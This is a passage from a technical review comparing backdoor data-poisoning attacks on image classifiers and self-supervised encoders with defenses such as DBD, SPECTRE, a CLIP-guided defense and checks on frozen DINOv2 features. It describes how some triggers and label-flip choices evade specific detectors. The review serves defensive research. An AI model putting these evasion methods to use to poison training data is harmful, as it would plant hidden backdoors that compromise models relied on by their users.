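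DBD failed completely against one dirty-label attack in their tests, Adap-Blend, which poisons 1% of the training set and uses another 1% as cover samples. The attack's ASR was 64.9% without a defense and nearly 100% with DBD. Sabolić and colleagues say that its poisoned images still lie in dense regions of their original classes. Their relabeling results make this doubtful, since GSSD recovered the original class for 88.3% of the Blend images but only 36.5% of the Adap-Blend images. They attribute the low figure to poisoned images being more similar to the target class.

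They also state more generally that poisoned images leave the target class's region of the feature space, citing both SIG and LC, but LC was the only clean-label attack they tested. The CTRL measurements suggest that CTRL's triggered images instead end up among ordinary target-class images. GSSD looks for images that resemble another class or no class, so it would probably miss these images.

A trigger designed to exploit this can be too strong. Sabolić and colleagues used their own encoder to optimise a trigger that moved images towards the average features of the target class, and blended it in at 20%. The attack had an ASR of 100% without a defense, but GSSD classified it as disruptive and reduced the ASR to 0.27%. They suspect that the strong trigger made the images too similar to one another, which also seems to happen with CTRL when its trigger is too strong.

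### Triggers that augmentation removes

Augmentation, the random alteration of images during training, determines much of what an encoder keeps. Shejwalkar and colleagues concluded from tests on semi-supervised learning that an attacker should poison only target-class images, make the trigger as large as the image, and use a repeating pattern that withstands noise, much as CTRL does.

They tested the advice on trigger size in ordinary supervised training, where nothing else about the learning method interferes. Strong augmentation cut the attack success rate of a small clean-label patch on CIFAR-10 from 83.4% to zero. The full-size grid's success rate fell only from 99.8% to 88.9%, even though the grid was added to far fewer images.

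DBD stops both WaNet, which warps the whole picture, and SSBA, which adds noise throughout, so size alone doesn't get a trigger past the defense. Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2025) offer an explanation in *Invisible Backdoor Attack against Self-supervised Learning*. If an encoder has learned perfectly to give every altered view of a picture the same features, and the trigger is one of those alterations, then a triggered picture has the same features as the original. No classifier built on those features can treat the two differently.

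Real encoders are imperfect, but they also learn to ignore changes that only resemble the augmentations. Zhang and colleagues found that a network pretrained with SimCLR could hardly distinguish WaNet's warped images from augmented ones. Attacking encoders with WaNet's trigger gave an average ASR of 10.9% over six pairs of datasets. Their attacker controlled the encoder's training, so someone who can only poison the data would presumably do no better. Their own trigger, designed to change colours in ways that augmentation doesn't, averaged 99.1%.

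BPP doesn't fit this explanation easily. It changes colours, as augmentation does, but evades DBD on CIFAR-10. Perhaps reducing the number of distinct colours leaves visible steps in smooth areas that shifting the colours would not remove.

CTRL's trigger is close to the limit of what self-supervised features keep. According to *DSBA* (2026), a pretrained ResNet-18 could not distinguish CTRL's triggered images from augmented ones, and such an overlap can disrupt the backdoor. In *Backdooring Self-Supervised Contrastive Learning by Noisy Alignment*, Chen, Gui and colleagues (2025) tested CTRL on CIFAR-10 with four self-supervised methods. Its attack success rate was 11% to 22% with random blurring, a common augmentation, and 40% to 81% without it.

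The original CTRL experiments used cropping, flipping and colour changes but no blurring, so they probably overstate the threat to encoders trained with the usual augmentations. Li and colleagues found that adding strong noise to the training images also weakened the attack, cutting CTRL's ASR to 16%, but it lowered clean accuracy by 2.1 points. Weaker noise left the ASR high.

Blurring may also explain why SIG survives DBD better than CTRL does, even though CTRL was designed for encoders. SIG's stripes repeat about every five pixels on a CIFAR-10 image, while part of CTRL's pattern is much finer, so blurring should damage CTRL more. This explanation requires that the DBD runs in the comparison used blurring. Retraining DBD's encoder with and without blurring would be a simple test.

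### Keeping a small patch in the crop

An attacker can also arrange the image so that cropping helps plant the trigger. Chen and colleagues do this with Noisy Alignment, which places a picture of the target class, say a dog, beside an unrelated picture with a small patch in the middle. If one random crop lands on the dog and the other on the patched picture, training makes the two crops' features similar.

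This teaches the encoder to associate the patch with dogs. Because the patch appears on an unrelated picture, the encoder also learns to ignore the rest of the picture when the patch is present. For the attack to work at test time, the encoder must likewise ignore the rest of a patched image, such as a photograph of a panda.

Chen and colleagues calculated which layout makes such pairs of crops most likely. The two pictures should be the same size and fill the canvas, with the patch at the centre of its picture. On a 100-class subset of ImageNet, about 650 composites gave an ASR between 65% and 97%, depending on the training method. On CIFAR-10, 2,500 composites gave 73% to 86% with a patch 8 pixels wide. A trigger therefore doesn't need to fill the image if the attacker can control what the crops contain.

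The attack is less suited to DBD's setting, where each image also has a label and an annotator would see two unrelated pictures in one frame. It is more dangerous to encoders trained on unchecked images.

Chen and colleagues write that detectors struggle to find their attack, but this is true mainly of the larger dataset. These are the AUROC figures:

| Detector | CIFAR-10 | 100 ImageNet classes |
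|---|---|---|
| DECREE | 0.96 | 0.31 |
| DeDe | 0.87 | 0.58 |
| Beatrix | 0.99 | Not reported |

All three detectors work well on CIFAR-10. On the ImageNet subset, DeDe is only slightly better than guessing and DECREE is worse. Requiring each crop to cover at least 80% of the picture breaks the attack, reducing the attack success rate from 82.3% to 0.5%. But it also reduced clean accuracy from 66.1% to 42.9%, because the encoder needs small crops to learn well.

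High success rates can also be misleading. *Backdoor Contrastive Learning via Bi-level Trigger Optimization* (2024) argues that existing triggers fail to move images close enough to the target class, and introduces BLTO, which optimises the trigger against a simulation of the victim's training. Chen and colleagues measured an attack success rate of about 99% for BLTO on CIFAR-10. But its trigger already worked 80% to 90% of the time on encoders trained without poison, so the backdoor added only 9 to 18 percentage points.

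### Why false labels stand out

FLIP and GCB cannot affect an encoder trained without labels, so a truck that the attacker has relabeled "deer" stays among the other trucks in feature space, most of which have correct labels.

When FLIP targets trucks, it relabels roughly a quarter of them. Suppose the relabeled trucks are spread evenly among the other trucks in feature space, and nearly all are now labeled "deer". A classifier on the frozen features can't separate the two groups, so it gives every truck a probability of about 0.75 for "truck" and 0.25 for "deer". The correctly labeled trucks have a loss of 0.29 and the relabeled ones a loss of 1.39. DBD keeps the labels of the half of the dataset with the lowest loss, so it should remove most of the false labels. The low ASRs that Xu and colleagues report for both attacks under DBD are consistent with this, though they didn't publish the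 losses or features behind them.

GCB could in principle defeat DBD without influencing the encoder. If the features capture the property that GCB's relabeled images share, the classifier can learn to associate that property with the false label, and those images would no longer have a high loss. But GCB usually picks a colour cast, and self-supervised training randomly shifts colours and turns some views grey, which makes the encoder less likely to capture the cast. An attacker might have more success with a property that augmentation leaves intact, such as a certain kind of background.

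## Experiments that change only what a detector reads

ABL and DBD differ in more than the evidence they use to pick out poisoned samples. ABL unlearns 1% of the dataset, while DBD removes the labels from half of it and trains on guessed labels instead. When DBD stops FLIP and ABL doesn't, the reason could be DBD's label-free features, the amount of data set aside, or the training that follows. Two experiments help narrow down the cause by changing one part of a defense and keeping the rest.

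### One defense with half its evidence removed

The first experiment uses the CLIP-guided defense by Xu and colleagues. CLIP is a public model trained on a very large collection of images with their captions. It can classify a new picture by comparing it with the names of the possible classes, so it needs no training on the dataset under suspicion. The defense computes two losses for each image *x* with attached label *y*:

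*s*_CLIP = −log *p*(*y* | *x*; CLIP)

*s*_victim = −log *p*(*y* | *x*; victim model after five passes).

A high first loss means CLIP's prediction conflicts with the label, and a low second loss means the victim model learned the example early, which is also ABL's sign of poison. The defense ranks all examples by each loss and treats those with the highest first losses or the lowest second losses as suspect. It then fine-tunes the victim model to simultaneously relearn the trusted examples, unlearn the suspect ones, and move its predictions on the suspect ones towards CLIP's.

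In an appendix, Xu and colleagues used only one of the two losses to choose the suspect images. The table gives the average attack success rate (ASR) in percent for each kind of attack on CIFAR-10.

| Loss used to choose suspects | Dirty-label, fixed | Dirty-label, dynamic | Clean-label | Clean-image |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP's only | 0.6 | 4.7 | 46.4 | 3.6 |
| Victim model's only | 1.0 | 57.7 | 1.3 | 38.7 |
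| Both | 0.0 | 0.3 | 0.0 | 0.2 |

Clean accuracy (CA) stayed above 90% throughout, so none of the low figures comes from a ruined classifier.

The crossed pattern now appears within a single defense, which is much stronger evidence than the contrast between ABL and DBD. Those two defenses differ in both the evidence they use and their later training, so comparing them can't show which difference let an attack through. Xu and colleagues also showed how much the later steps can matter. When they used both losses to choose the suspect images but left out the step that moves predictions towards CLIP's, the clean-label attacks had an ASR of 93.8%, although the defense had the same evidence as before.

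A detector that uses CLIP's loss also catches most of the dynamic attacks, which use false labels. A detector that uses the victim model's loss leaves more than half of their effect intact, probably because some of them add noise images.

The ablation has some weaknesses. Xu and colleagues describe it as a change in how they split the dataset, so the version that uses only the victim's loss presumably still relies on CLIP during fine-tuning. That may be why the average ASR of clean-image attacks fell to 38.7% in that version, whereas ABL left both attacks at nearly 100%. The averages also don't show how each attack fared. The 38.7% covers two clean-image attacks, so one could have kept an ASR of 77.4% while the other fell to zero. The 46.4% covers three clean-label attacks, and one alone could raise the average to at most 33.3%, so at least two must have had an ASR above zero.

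The bottom row is also a less fair comparison than the two above it. If each ranking contributes the same share of the dataset, using both can flag up to twice as many images, which could explain some of the improvement.

### Two ways to check a label against features

Dey and Islam ran a more tightly controlled experiment on one attack, FLIP, to find out whether detectors for poisoned data struggle because of the calculation they perform or because of the features they examine. Those features usually come from the victim model, which has learned from the false labels.

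Their simplest calculation is a neighbor-disagreement score. For each image *i*, it finds the *k* images with the most similar features and counts how many have a different label:

*d*(*i*) = (number of the *k* nearest neighbors whose label differs from *i*'s) / *k*.

Suppose *k* = 20 and a dog photograph is falsely labeled "cat". If 17 of its neighbors are labeled "dog" and three are labeled "cat", its score is 0.85. If the features instead place it among images labeled "cat", so that only four neighbors have a different label, its score is 0.2 and the false label looks ordinary.

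The second calculation compares the image with a prototype of each class. Let *f*ᵢ be the features of image *i*, scaled to length 1, and let μ_*c* be the average features of all images labeled *c*, scaled in the same way. Writing *y*′ᵢ for the attached label, the prototype score is

*p*(*i*) = max over *c* of *f*ᵢ·μ_*c* − *f*ᵢ·μ_*y*′ᵢ.

The dot denotes similarity, so the score measures how much better the image matches its closest class than its attached label. The score is zero when the attached label is the closest class, which was true for about 92% of the images on one of the frozen encoders.

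Some of the images that go into a prototype have false labels. Dey and Islam reduce their influence by discarding the 20% of each class farthest from a provisional prototype and averaging the rest again. They call this the trimmed version. Neither score requires trusted labels.

The prototype score also ranks the most suspicious images more finely than *d* does. With 20 neighbors, *d* can take only 21 values, and in the truck attack 396 images tied at the maximum of 1.0. The prototype score has thousands of distinct values among the images that a defender might delete.

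### The same check in different feature spaces

Dey and Islam applied these scores to features from several encoders while keeping the images and the false labels fixed. One set of features came from the last layer before the output of the victim model, a ResNet-32. Others came from DINOv2, a public image encoder trained without labels on web images. DINOv2 stays frozen, so FLIP's labels can't change its features.

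In the attack that makes a model classify dogs as "cat", the neighbor-disagreement score had an AUROC of 0.546 on the victim's features, hardly better than guessing. Its AUROC was 0.967 on the features of the smaller DINOv2 model.

That leaves two possible reasons why the victim's features did so badly. Training with labels may simply give poor features for finding labeling mistakes, or the network may have done badly because it had fitted these particular false labels. To test this, Dey and Islam trained another ResNet-32 with the same images and procedure but with every label correct, and checked FLIP's labels against its features. The AUROC rose to 0.995. Training with labels can therefore produce excellent features for this check, and the victim's features did badly because the network had fitted the false labels.

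This control is not a usable defense, since anyone who had all the correct labels would not need to look for false ones. Its near-perfect score is also somewhat inflated, because the network had trained on the correct label of every image it was later used to check, so its features partly encode the answers. A network trained on correctly labeled photographs from elsewhere would probably do less well. The comparison with the victim is still valid because the two networks differ only in the labels they were trained on.

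Jha and colleagues had already seen a sign of this effect in their FLIP paper. In a two-dimensional map of a trained model's features, the relabeled images had begun to merge with the target class. If the target class is "cat", a relabeled image that has merged with it has neighbors labeled "cat", so a check for disagreement between the image's label and its neighbors' labels finds little.

The area under the precision-recall curve, about 0.03 for a random ranking, gives a fuller picture.

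| Attack and score | Victim's features | DINOv2, smaller | DINOv2, larger | Network trained on correct labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Truck to deer, neighbor disagreement | 0.26 | 0.61 | 0.74 | 0.97 |
| Truck to deer, trimmed prototype | 0.27 | 0.98 | 0.99 | 1.00 |
| Dog to cat, neighbor disagreement | 0.05 | 0.35 | 0.52 | 0.86 |
| Dog to cat, trimmed prototype | 0.04 | 0.73 | 0.87 | 1.00 |

Good features seem to be necessary for either score to work well, but the choice of score then makes a large difference, so Dey and Islam go too far in concluding that the outcome depends on the feature space and not the calculation. On the victim's features, both scores are about equally poor. But in the dog attack, moving the neighbor score from the victim's features to those of the smaller DINOv2 model raises the area by 0.30, and switching to the trimmed prototype score on the same DINOv2 features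 raises it by another 0.38.

DINOv2 also separates the CIFAR-10 classes well, which it may not do on other datasets. A nearest-neighbor classifier on its features labels 96.3% of CIFAR-10 images correctly without further training of the encoder. Both scores depend on the encoder placing images of the same class close together. Dey and Islam name this dependence as their main limitation, and they did not test medical scans, satellite pictures or other images that DINOv2 may represent less well.

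The experiment also covers only half of the crossed pattern, because Dey and Islam did not test a clean-label attack such as SIG. Under SIG, a striped airplane's label should match its neighbors' labels on any good encoder. The closest evidence is the 46.4% ASR against the CLIP-only version of Xu and colleagues' defense.

### SPECTRE and its predecessors

At least one defense that uses the victim's features succeeds against FLIP, even though those features are poor for these checks. It belongs to a family of methods that look for unusual groups of images within a class rather than checking whether individual labels fit.

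*Activation clustering*, the simplest of these methods, takes the victim's features for all images with the same label and divides them into two groups with the k-means algorithm. *Detecting Backdoor Attacks on Deep Neural Networks by Activation Clustering* (2018) explains that a backdoored network assigns both ordinary and triggered images to the target class, but for different reasons, and its internal activations should reflect the difference. However, k-means returns two groups even when nobody has poisoned the data, as *An Overview of Backdoor Attacks Against Deep Neural Networks and Possible Defences* (2021) points out.

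*Spectral signatures*, introduced by Tran, Li and Mądry (2018) in *Spectral Signatures in Backdoor Attacks*, looks for a direction instead of a group. For each label, it subtracts the average features *m* and finds the direction *v* in which the remaining features vary most. Each image then gets the outlier score

τᵢ = ((*r*ᵢ − *m*)·*v*)²,

where *r*ᵢ is the image's features. The defender deletes the images with the highest scores and retrains. Tran and colleagues tried the same calculation directly on the pixels, where it didn't work. A trigger is only a small part of the variation among photographs, but it is a strong clue to the label, so training amplifies it in the features.

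The method fails when the clean images vary more in some other direction. Suppose the clean features of a class have a standard deviation of 10 in one direction and 1 in another, and 5% of the images in the class are poisoned, which shifts their features by 5 in the second direction. The poison raises the variance there from 1 to about 2.2, but the variance in the first direction is 100, so *v* points along the first direction and the scores don't separate poisoned images from clean ones.

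SPECTRE, by Hayase, Kong and colleagues (2021), corrects for this. It reduces the number of feature dimensions, then estimates how the clean images vary, with methods that tolerate a minority of corrupted examples. It uses that estimate to rescale the features so that clean images vary equally in every direction. In the example, the first direction now has a variance of 1 and the second still has 2.2, so the poisoned images stand out. A final score gives more weight to directions with excess variance, and the defender deletes 1.5 times as many images as they think the attacker poisoned.

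In one test, Hayase and colleagues used 250 mislabeled training images, each with one altered pixel. The attack succeeded 89.0% of the time without a defense, 88.0% with spectral signatures and 90.4% with clustering, but only 0.1% with SPECTRE.

SPECTRE also removed every poisoned image in nine versions of the label-consistent attack (LC), each with 62 to 250 poisoned images. Those attacks are small, and the same paper's tests with SIG-like stripes were not clean-label because they used trucks labeled "deer". Even so, SPECTRE has stopped examples of both kinds of attack while using the victim's own features.

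### What stops FLIP, and what it costs

Jha and colleagues tested FLIP against all three methods when they introduced it. With 1,500 flipped labels and a striped trigger, the attack success rate was 86.3% after clustering, 79.4% after spectral signatures, and 1.7% after SPECTRE, with a clean accuracy of 91.5% for SPECTRE. They recommended that practitioners use SPECTRE. Dey and Islam say that they began their project by claiming that existing defenses were inadequate against FLIP, and that they dropped the claim after going back to this result.

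They then reproduced the SPECTRE result and compared it with the result of using prototype scores on frozen DINOv2 features to delete the same poison. The figures are averages over three training runs.

| Attack and defense | Images deleted | CA (%) | ASR (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Truck to deer, none | 0 | 89.5 | 99.7 |
| Truck to deer, SPECTRE | 10,000 | 90.9 | 0.97 |
| Truck to deer, trimmed prototype | 2,981 | 92.2 | 0.20 |
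| Dog to cat, none | 0 | 89.3 | 94.7 |
| Dog to cat, SPECTRE | 10,000 | 89.1 | 51.3 |
| Dog to cat, trimmed prototype | 2,728 | 91.9 | 24.3 |

Both defenses stop the truck attack. SPECTRE deletes 20% of every class to do so, while the prototype check deletes 6% of the dataset and restores nearly all the accuracy lost to the attack. Neither is enough against the dog attack, even allowing for the 6.1% that comes from ordinary confusion between dogs and cats. For two other pairs, cars classified as "truck" and cats classified as "dog", the prototype check also left about a quarter of the triggered images misclassified.

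The gap between the defenses is even larger when measured in clean images lost. To catch 90% of FLIP's labels in the truck attack, the prototype check deletes 69 clean images, while SPECTRE deletes 8,555, activation clustering 8,630 and spectral signatures 11,145. Finding each 90% cut-off requires the true list of poisoned samples, which a real defender doesn't have.

This comparison probably makes SPECTRE look more wasteful than it has to be. Dey and Islam spread its deletions evenly over all ten classes, reasoning that a defender doesn't know the target class. But Hayase and colleagues designed SPECTRE with a step that finds the target class. That step identified the correct class in every experiment where the undefended attack succeeded more than 33% of the time. Dey and Islam do not report trying it on FLIP.

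When given the target class in the dog attack, SPECTRE caught 82.8% of the false labels but also flagged 1,739 clean images. The prototype check caught 90.0% and flagged 2,082 clean images, which is a similar result. The advantage of frozen features over SPECTRE is therefore well supported for trucks, but for dogs it depends on whether SPECTRE can identify the target class.

How a defender allocates a fixed number of deletions matters as much as the score itself. In the dog attack, Dey and Islam first had SPECTRE delete the 2,728 highest-scoring images in the whole dataset. Of these, 2,372 came from outside the class labeled "cat", and the deletions caught only 23.3% of the poison. Deleting the same number of images within that class caught 80.5%. SPECTRE's scores are meaningful only within a class, so the first result reflected the dataset-wide cut-off more than the method.

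Frozen features also save time. Running all 50,000 images through the smaller DINOv2 model takes about 8% as long as training the classifier once. SPECTRE needs a fully trained victim model before it can score anything, so the whole process takes two training runs, compared with 1.08 using frozen features.

These results all come from CIFAR-10, a ResNet-32, one working trigger and 1,500 flipped labels. A dataset with more classes might have more pairs as hard to tell apart as dogs and cats.

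### Where frozen features make detection worse

Replacing the victim's features does not help every detector, which suggests that those features are not simply bad. Dey and Islam found that, within the target class of the dog attack, activation clustering's AUROC fell from 0.903 on the victim's features to 0.122 on DINOv2's.

Dey and Islam explain this by noting that clustering uses the labels only to sort the images into classes, then searches each class for a separate group. The victim model creates such a group as it learns the backdoor, but DINOv2 has learned no backdoor. On DINOv2's features, k-means divided the images labeled "cat" into groups of 47.7% and 52.3%, a split they take to be unrelated to the poison.

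The AUROC of 0.122 suggests that the split is related to the poisoning, since an unrelated split would score about 0.5 and reversing this ranking would give 0.878. The relabeled dogs probably ended up mostly in the larger group, while the detector treats the smaller group as suspicious. DINOv2 may well have separated doglike images from catlike ones, but when the split is nearly even, a defender can't tell which half is poisoned.

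The 0.903 also limits what the feature swap can prove about the victim model, whose features do contain evidence of the attack. If the relabeled dogs lie together within the "cat" class, clustering can find them as a group, but the neighbor check finds no disagreement because each dog's nearest neighbors have the same false label. Fitting the poison makes the features useless for tests that compare an example's label with its neighbors' labels, but it can help tests that look for an odd group, which is presumably how SPECTRE stops the truck attack.

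### Better detection scores, worse models

Dey and Islam judged each defense by retraining the victim model on the data left after its deletions, and the results often disagreed with the detection scores. They compared their checks with Confident Learning, the method behind CleanLab, using the same DINOv2 features and the same number of deletions. In the dog attack, Confident Learning had a higher AUROC than the trimmed prototype score (0.959 vs. 0.951). But the model retrained after Confident Learning's deletions had an ASR of 67.3%, compared with 25.7% when the prototype score was used.

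AUROC measures the whole ranking, but a defender who deletes about 5% of the dataset uses only the very top. The area under the precision-recall curve gives the top more weight, and here it correctly favored the prototype score (0.727) over Confident Learning (0.353).

Even that measure can fail to predict the ASR after retraining. In the truck attack, the neighbor score and Confident Learning had similar areas, 0.614 and 0.584, but the retrained models had ASRs of 8.6% and 51.3%. Dey and Islam also point to smaller reversals, such as a prototype score that detected more poison but left a higher ASR, 25.7% instead of 23.0%. That gap could easily be due to chance, since the ASR in the dog attack varied by about 2.5 points between training runs.

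The number of false labels that remain after deletion may explain much of the disagreement. In the truck attack, the neighbor check missed 8.7% of the 1,500 flips, or about 130. Jha and colleagues found that an attack with 150 flips succeeds 12.4% of the time, close to the 8.6% that Dey and Islam measured. With 300 flips the rate was 54.9%, so Confident Learning would need to miss only about 300 to leave an ASR of 51.3%. A few hundred flipped images are enough for a working backdoor, even though they hardly affect an average over 50,000.

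## Defenses that combine signals, and attackers who know them

The one-signal tests showed that the CLIP-guided defense needs both CLIP's loss and the victim model's loss, because either one alone leaves some kind of attack largely intact. An attacker must therefore evade both signals at once.

### How the CLIP-guided defense splits and repairs

Xu and colleagues convert both losses to ranks between 0 and 1, so that the same cutoffs can serve for every dataset. Let *r*_CLIP and *r*_victim be an example's two ranks, with 1 for the highest loss. The defense then forms two groups:

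trusted: *r*_CLIP ≤ 1 − σ₁ and *r*_victim ≥ σ₁

suspect: *r*_CLIP > 1 − σ₂ or *r*_victim < σ₂.

An example is trusted only if it passes both tests, and it is suspect if it fails either one. Examples that fall between the cutoffs belong to neither group and are not used in the repair. The paper gives the cutoffs σ₁ and σ₂ as 0.1 and 0.2 in one place and as 0.2 and 0.1 in another. The second version must be right, because the groups would overlap if σ₁ were smaller than σ₂. It also fits the paper's remark that about 70% of the data ends up trusted.

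With σ₂ at 0.1, the suspect group contains between 10% and 20% of the training set. On CIFAR-10 that is 5,000 to 10,000 images, of which at most 2,500 are poisoned in the main experiments. At least half of the suspect images are therefore clean, so the repair has to work despite many false positives.

The repair fine-tunes the victim model to minimise

*L* = *L*_relearn + λ₁ *L*_unlearn + λ₂ *L*_distill.

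*L*_relearn is the cross-entropy on the trusted group. *L*_unlearn is minus the cross-entropy on the suspect group, so reducing it lowers the probability of each suspect image's attached label. *L*_distill is the Kullback–Leibler divergence between CLIP's predictions and the model's on the suspect group, which is zero when the two agree. Unlearning doesn't favour any other label over the attached one's alternatives, so distillation trains the model towards CLIP's prediction, which usually restores the correct label for a clean image in the suspect group.

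On CIFAR-10, relearning alone left an average attack success rate (ASR) of 86.3%. Adding distillation reduced it to 13.5%, and then adding unlearning reduced it to 0.1%. Distillation alone left a clean accuracy (CA) of only 34.1%.

In the comparison of eleven attacks, the complete defense kept every ASR at or below 0.7%, with FLIP at 0.5% and SIG and GCB at zero. Clean accuracy averaged 93.2%, 1.5 points higher than with no defense. After the victim model was trained, splitting the data and repairing the model took 158 seconds. The defense did slightly worse at a 1% poison rate, with ASRs of 4.6% for CTRL, 2.8% for LC and 2.7% for BadNets. Xu and colleagues also report low ASRs at a 10% rate, but the undefended figures for seven of the attacks are identical to those at 5%, so those rows probably come from the same victim models.

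### Where CLIP is nearly guessing

CLIP's loss is useful only if CLIP can recognise the images. Xu and colleagues tested the defense on 17 datasets with three attacks, Blend, BPP and CTRL. It failed outright once, against BPP on SVHN, a dataset of photographed house numbers, where the ASR stayed at 100%. CLIP classifies only 13.4% of those digits correctly, compared with 10% for random guessing.

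Blend and CTRL did not survive on SVHN, at 0.1% and 8.6%. One would expect this if the victim model's loss were the only signal still working, because ABL, which relies on that kind of loss, also stops Blend and fails on BPP. By the same reasoning, FLIP and GCB should survive on a dataset like SVHN, since their relabeled images have a high loss under the victim model. Xu and colleagues did not test this on any of the 17 datasets. They left out clean-image attacks because FLIP is weak on large datasets and GCB takes a lot of compute to run.

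A better version of CLIP mostly fixes the problem. Xu and colleagues showed this for BPP on SVHN and on PCAM, a set of tissue images with two classes:

| Dataset | Version of CLIP | CLIP's accuracy (%) | ASR after the defense (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| SVHN | Original | 13.4 | 100 |
| SVHN | Trained on LAION-400M | 27.7 | 15.2 |
| SVHN | Trained on LAION-2B | 38.8 | 2.6 |
| PCAM | Original | 52.3 | 69.5 |
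| PCAM | BioMed | 60.1 | 15.8 |
| PCAM | PubMed | 62.7 | 6.1 |

Xu and colleagues describe SVHN as the sole exception, which is true of the 17 datasets, but the original CLIP was barely better than guessing on both SVHN and PCAM.

They also report that the defense still works when they add noise to CLIP's output until its accuracy falls to 11.6% on CIFAR-100 or 7.5% on Tiny ImageNet. Both figures are below 13.4%, but because these datasets have 100 and 200 classes, CLIP was still right about 12 and 15 times as often as chance, so its loss still carried information about the labels. A defender with an unusual dataset should compare CLIP's accuracy with chance rather than with a fixed threshold, and needs some reliable labels to measure that accuracy.

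A public model could also contain a backdoor. Xu and colleagues tested a CLIP model with the same BadNets trigger and target class as the victim model. The ASR was still only 0.1%, because the poisoned images could be identified from the victim's loss alone. BadNets is therefore a lenient test, and a backdoored CLIP would be more dangerous alongside an attack such as BPP, whose poisoned images are not detected using the victim's loss.

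### How hard the informed attacks press

Xu and colleagues then assumed an attacker who knows about the defense and can alter the training data but cannot control training. They tried one attack against each signal.

The first is a version of SIG that should be harder to learn, so that the poisoned images keep a higher loss under the victim model. The attacker divides the striped pattern into 16 patches, hides a random half of them in each image, and halves the strength of the rest. This attack had an ASR of 95.9% without the defense and 2.4% with it. The defense missed many poisoned images, but those had little of the trigger left. It caught the strongly striped images, and unlearning them was enough to bring the ASR down.

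The other attack is meant to confuse CLIP. The attacker blends images of two classes, such as a cat and a dog, and labels the result as a third class, such as "airplane". CLIP may not clearly favor cat or dog, but neither matches the label, so CLIP's loss on the image remains high. The defense cut the ASR from 85.0% to 0.3% when the attack used one pair of classes, and from 77.7% to 1.2% when it used all pairs.

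Neither test is very demanding. The random masking follows an earlier attack's method, and the blended images keep obviously wrong labels. Nobody optimised either attack against the two losses that the defense computes.

A clean-label attack already gets past CLIP because its labels are correct, so to evade both signals it only has to keep the victim's loss on the poisoned images from falling early. The attack in *Checkerboard* seems to do this, since its poisoned images never had unusually low losses under ABL. If that also holds after five passes of ordinary training, the CLIP-guided defense would put most of those images in its trusted group. Testing this would be more informative than testing another variation on SIG.

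In a clean-image attack, by contrast, the victim's loss on the relabeled images is already high, so the attacker only has to pick false labels to which CLIP assigns a fairly high probability. If CLIP gives a blurry dog a 40% chance of being a cat, the false label "cat" has a CLIP loss of only 0.92. Nobody has reported this attack against the CLIP-guided defense, but Dey and Islam ran a version of it against their own checks.

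### Choosing false labels that look plausible

Dey and Islam's informed attacker has the defender's encoder, scoring code and cutoff τ. The attacker starts from the flips that FLIP proposes and chooses a set *S* that maximises

the sum of FLIP's scores *s*(*xᵢ*) over *S*, subject to (the check's score for each flipped image) ≤ τ.

The attacker thus keeps the most useful flips among those that the check would pass.

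In the attack that makes a model classify dogs as "cat", the prototype check found only 1.4% of the flips chosen to evade it, although it had been the best check against ordinary FLIP. The coarser neighbor check found 58.5% of the same flips, but this comparison favours it because the flips were chosen to evade the prototype check. Better evidence for the neighbor check is that, at the same strictness, the attacker could place only 5 flips that passed it, compared with 579 that passed the prototype check. The neighbor check is harder to pass because a dog image has to lie among actual cat images, whereas the prototype check only requires it to resemble the average cat about as much as the average dog.

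Dey and Islam conclude that the check that looks best against an unaware attacker is the first to fail against one who knows about it. This is true of detection, but on this pair of classes, knowing the check gave the attacker almost no advantage after the model was retrained. When the attacker evaded the prototype check and the defender used it to delete 5% of the data, the ASR was 24.2%, compared with 24.3% for ordinary FLIP after a similar number of deletions.

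The reason is that plausible label flips make a weak backdoor. When a dog already looks like a cat, the network learns little from the label "cat". Even with no deletions, the informed attack stayed below 30%, compared with 94.7% for ordinary FLIP.

Switching checks did not help the defender much. Against the attacker who evaded the prototype check, the ASR was 24.2% with that check and 22.2% with the neighbor check, a difference that could easily be chance with only three training runs. At this deletion budget, the neighbor check had caught 45.0% of the flips and the prototype check 28.4%. Against the attacker who evaded the neighbor check, the ASR was 13.8% with that check and 15.8% with the prototype check. In both cases, deleting images lowered the ASR by only four or five points.

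These results are a lower limit on what an informed attacker can do. The attacker tested here chooses which images to flip but not their new labels, and does not train new expert networks to find labels that are both plausible and effective. Dey and Islam do not claim that their checks would withstand a stronger attacker.

### Counting the stealthy flips

How many labels an attacker can flip stealthily depends on the two classes. Dey and Islam compute the neighbor-disagreement score that each training image of class *a* would have if its label were *b*, then count the images that score 0.5 or less. A dog with 11 cats among its 20 nearest neighbors would score 0.45 as a "cat", so it counts as a stealthy flip. The calculation takes seconds on stored DINOv2 features and requires no attack or training. Dey and Islam did it for all 90 ordered pairs of CIFAR-10 classes, then compared the counts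 with the prototype check's results against ordinary FLIP on four pairs.

| Source and target | Stealthy flips | Area under precision-recall curve | ASR with no defense (%) | ASR after the prototype check (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Truck to deer | 0 | 0.976 | 99.7 | 0.2 |
| Car to truck | 72 | 0.789 | 99.4 | 24.6 |
| Cat to dog | 82 | 0.786 | 94.4 | 24.4 |
| Dog to cat | 265 | 0.727 | 94.7 | 24.3 |

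The count predicts detection fairly well, but it predicts only whether the backdoor survives, not how high the final ASR is. The backdoor disappears when the count is zero. When the count is above zero, about a quarter of the triggered images remain misclassified, whether the count is 72 or 265. The result for zero comes from a single pair, because Dey and Islam trained victim models for only one of the 29 pairs, out of 90, that have a count of zero.

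That pair shows why a count of zero matters. The unrestricted truck attack had an ASR of 99.9%, but it fell to 1.7% when each flipped truck had to have at least a tenth of its neighbors labeled "deer".

The count requires the correct labels, so it is useful for research, but a defender can't run it on suspicious data. It also somewhat understates the attacker's freedom, because once several neighboring dogs are labeled "cat", each makes the others look less out of place.

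### What a small set of trusted examples buys

Much of the difficulty so far comes from having no labels that the defender can rely on. With 2,500 trusted CIFAR-10 images, the four repair methods that Xu and colleagues tested did better on average against clean-image attacks, but the individual ASRs, in percent, vary widely:

| Attack | Fine-Pruning | ANP | I-BAU | MCR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CTRL | 98.5 | 3.8 | 25.4 | 99.3 |
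| SIG | 40.9 | 22.5 | 17.5 | 93.9 |
| LC | 34.7 | 51.1 | 5.3 | 100.0 |
| FLIP | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.3 | 0.3 |
| GCB | 35.4 | 0.0 | 12.8 | 90.0 |

All four methods remove FLIP, so 2,500 correct labels seem to be enough to undo it. Fine-Pruning removes neurons that are inactive on the trusted images, then retrains the network on those images. It cuts FLIP to 0.1% but has no effect on CTRL. ANP (adversarial neuron pruning) removes the neurons most sensitive to adversarial changes. It eliminates GCB but lowers clean accuracy from 88.6% to 81.2%.

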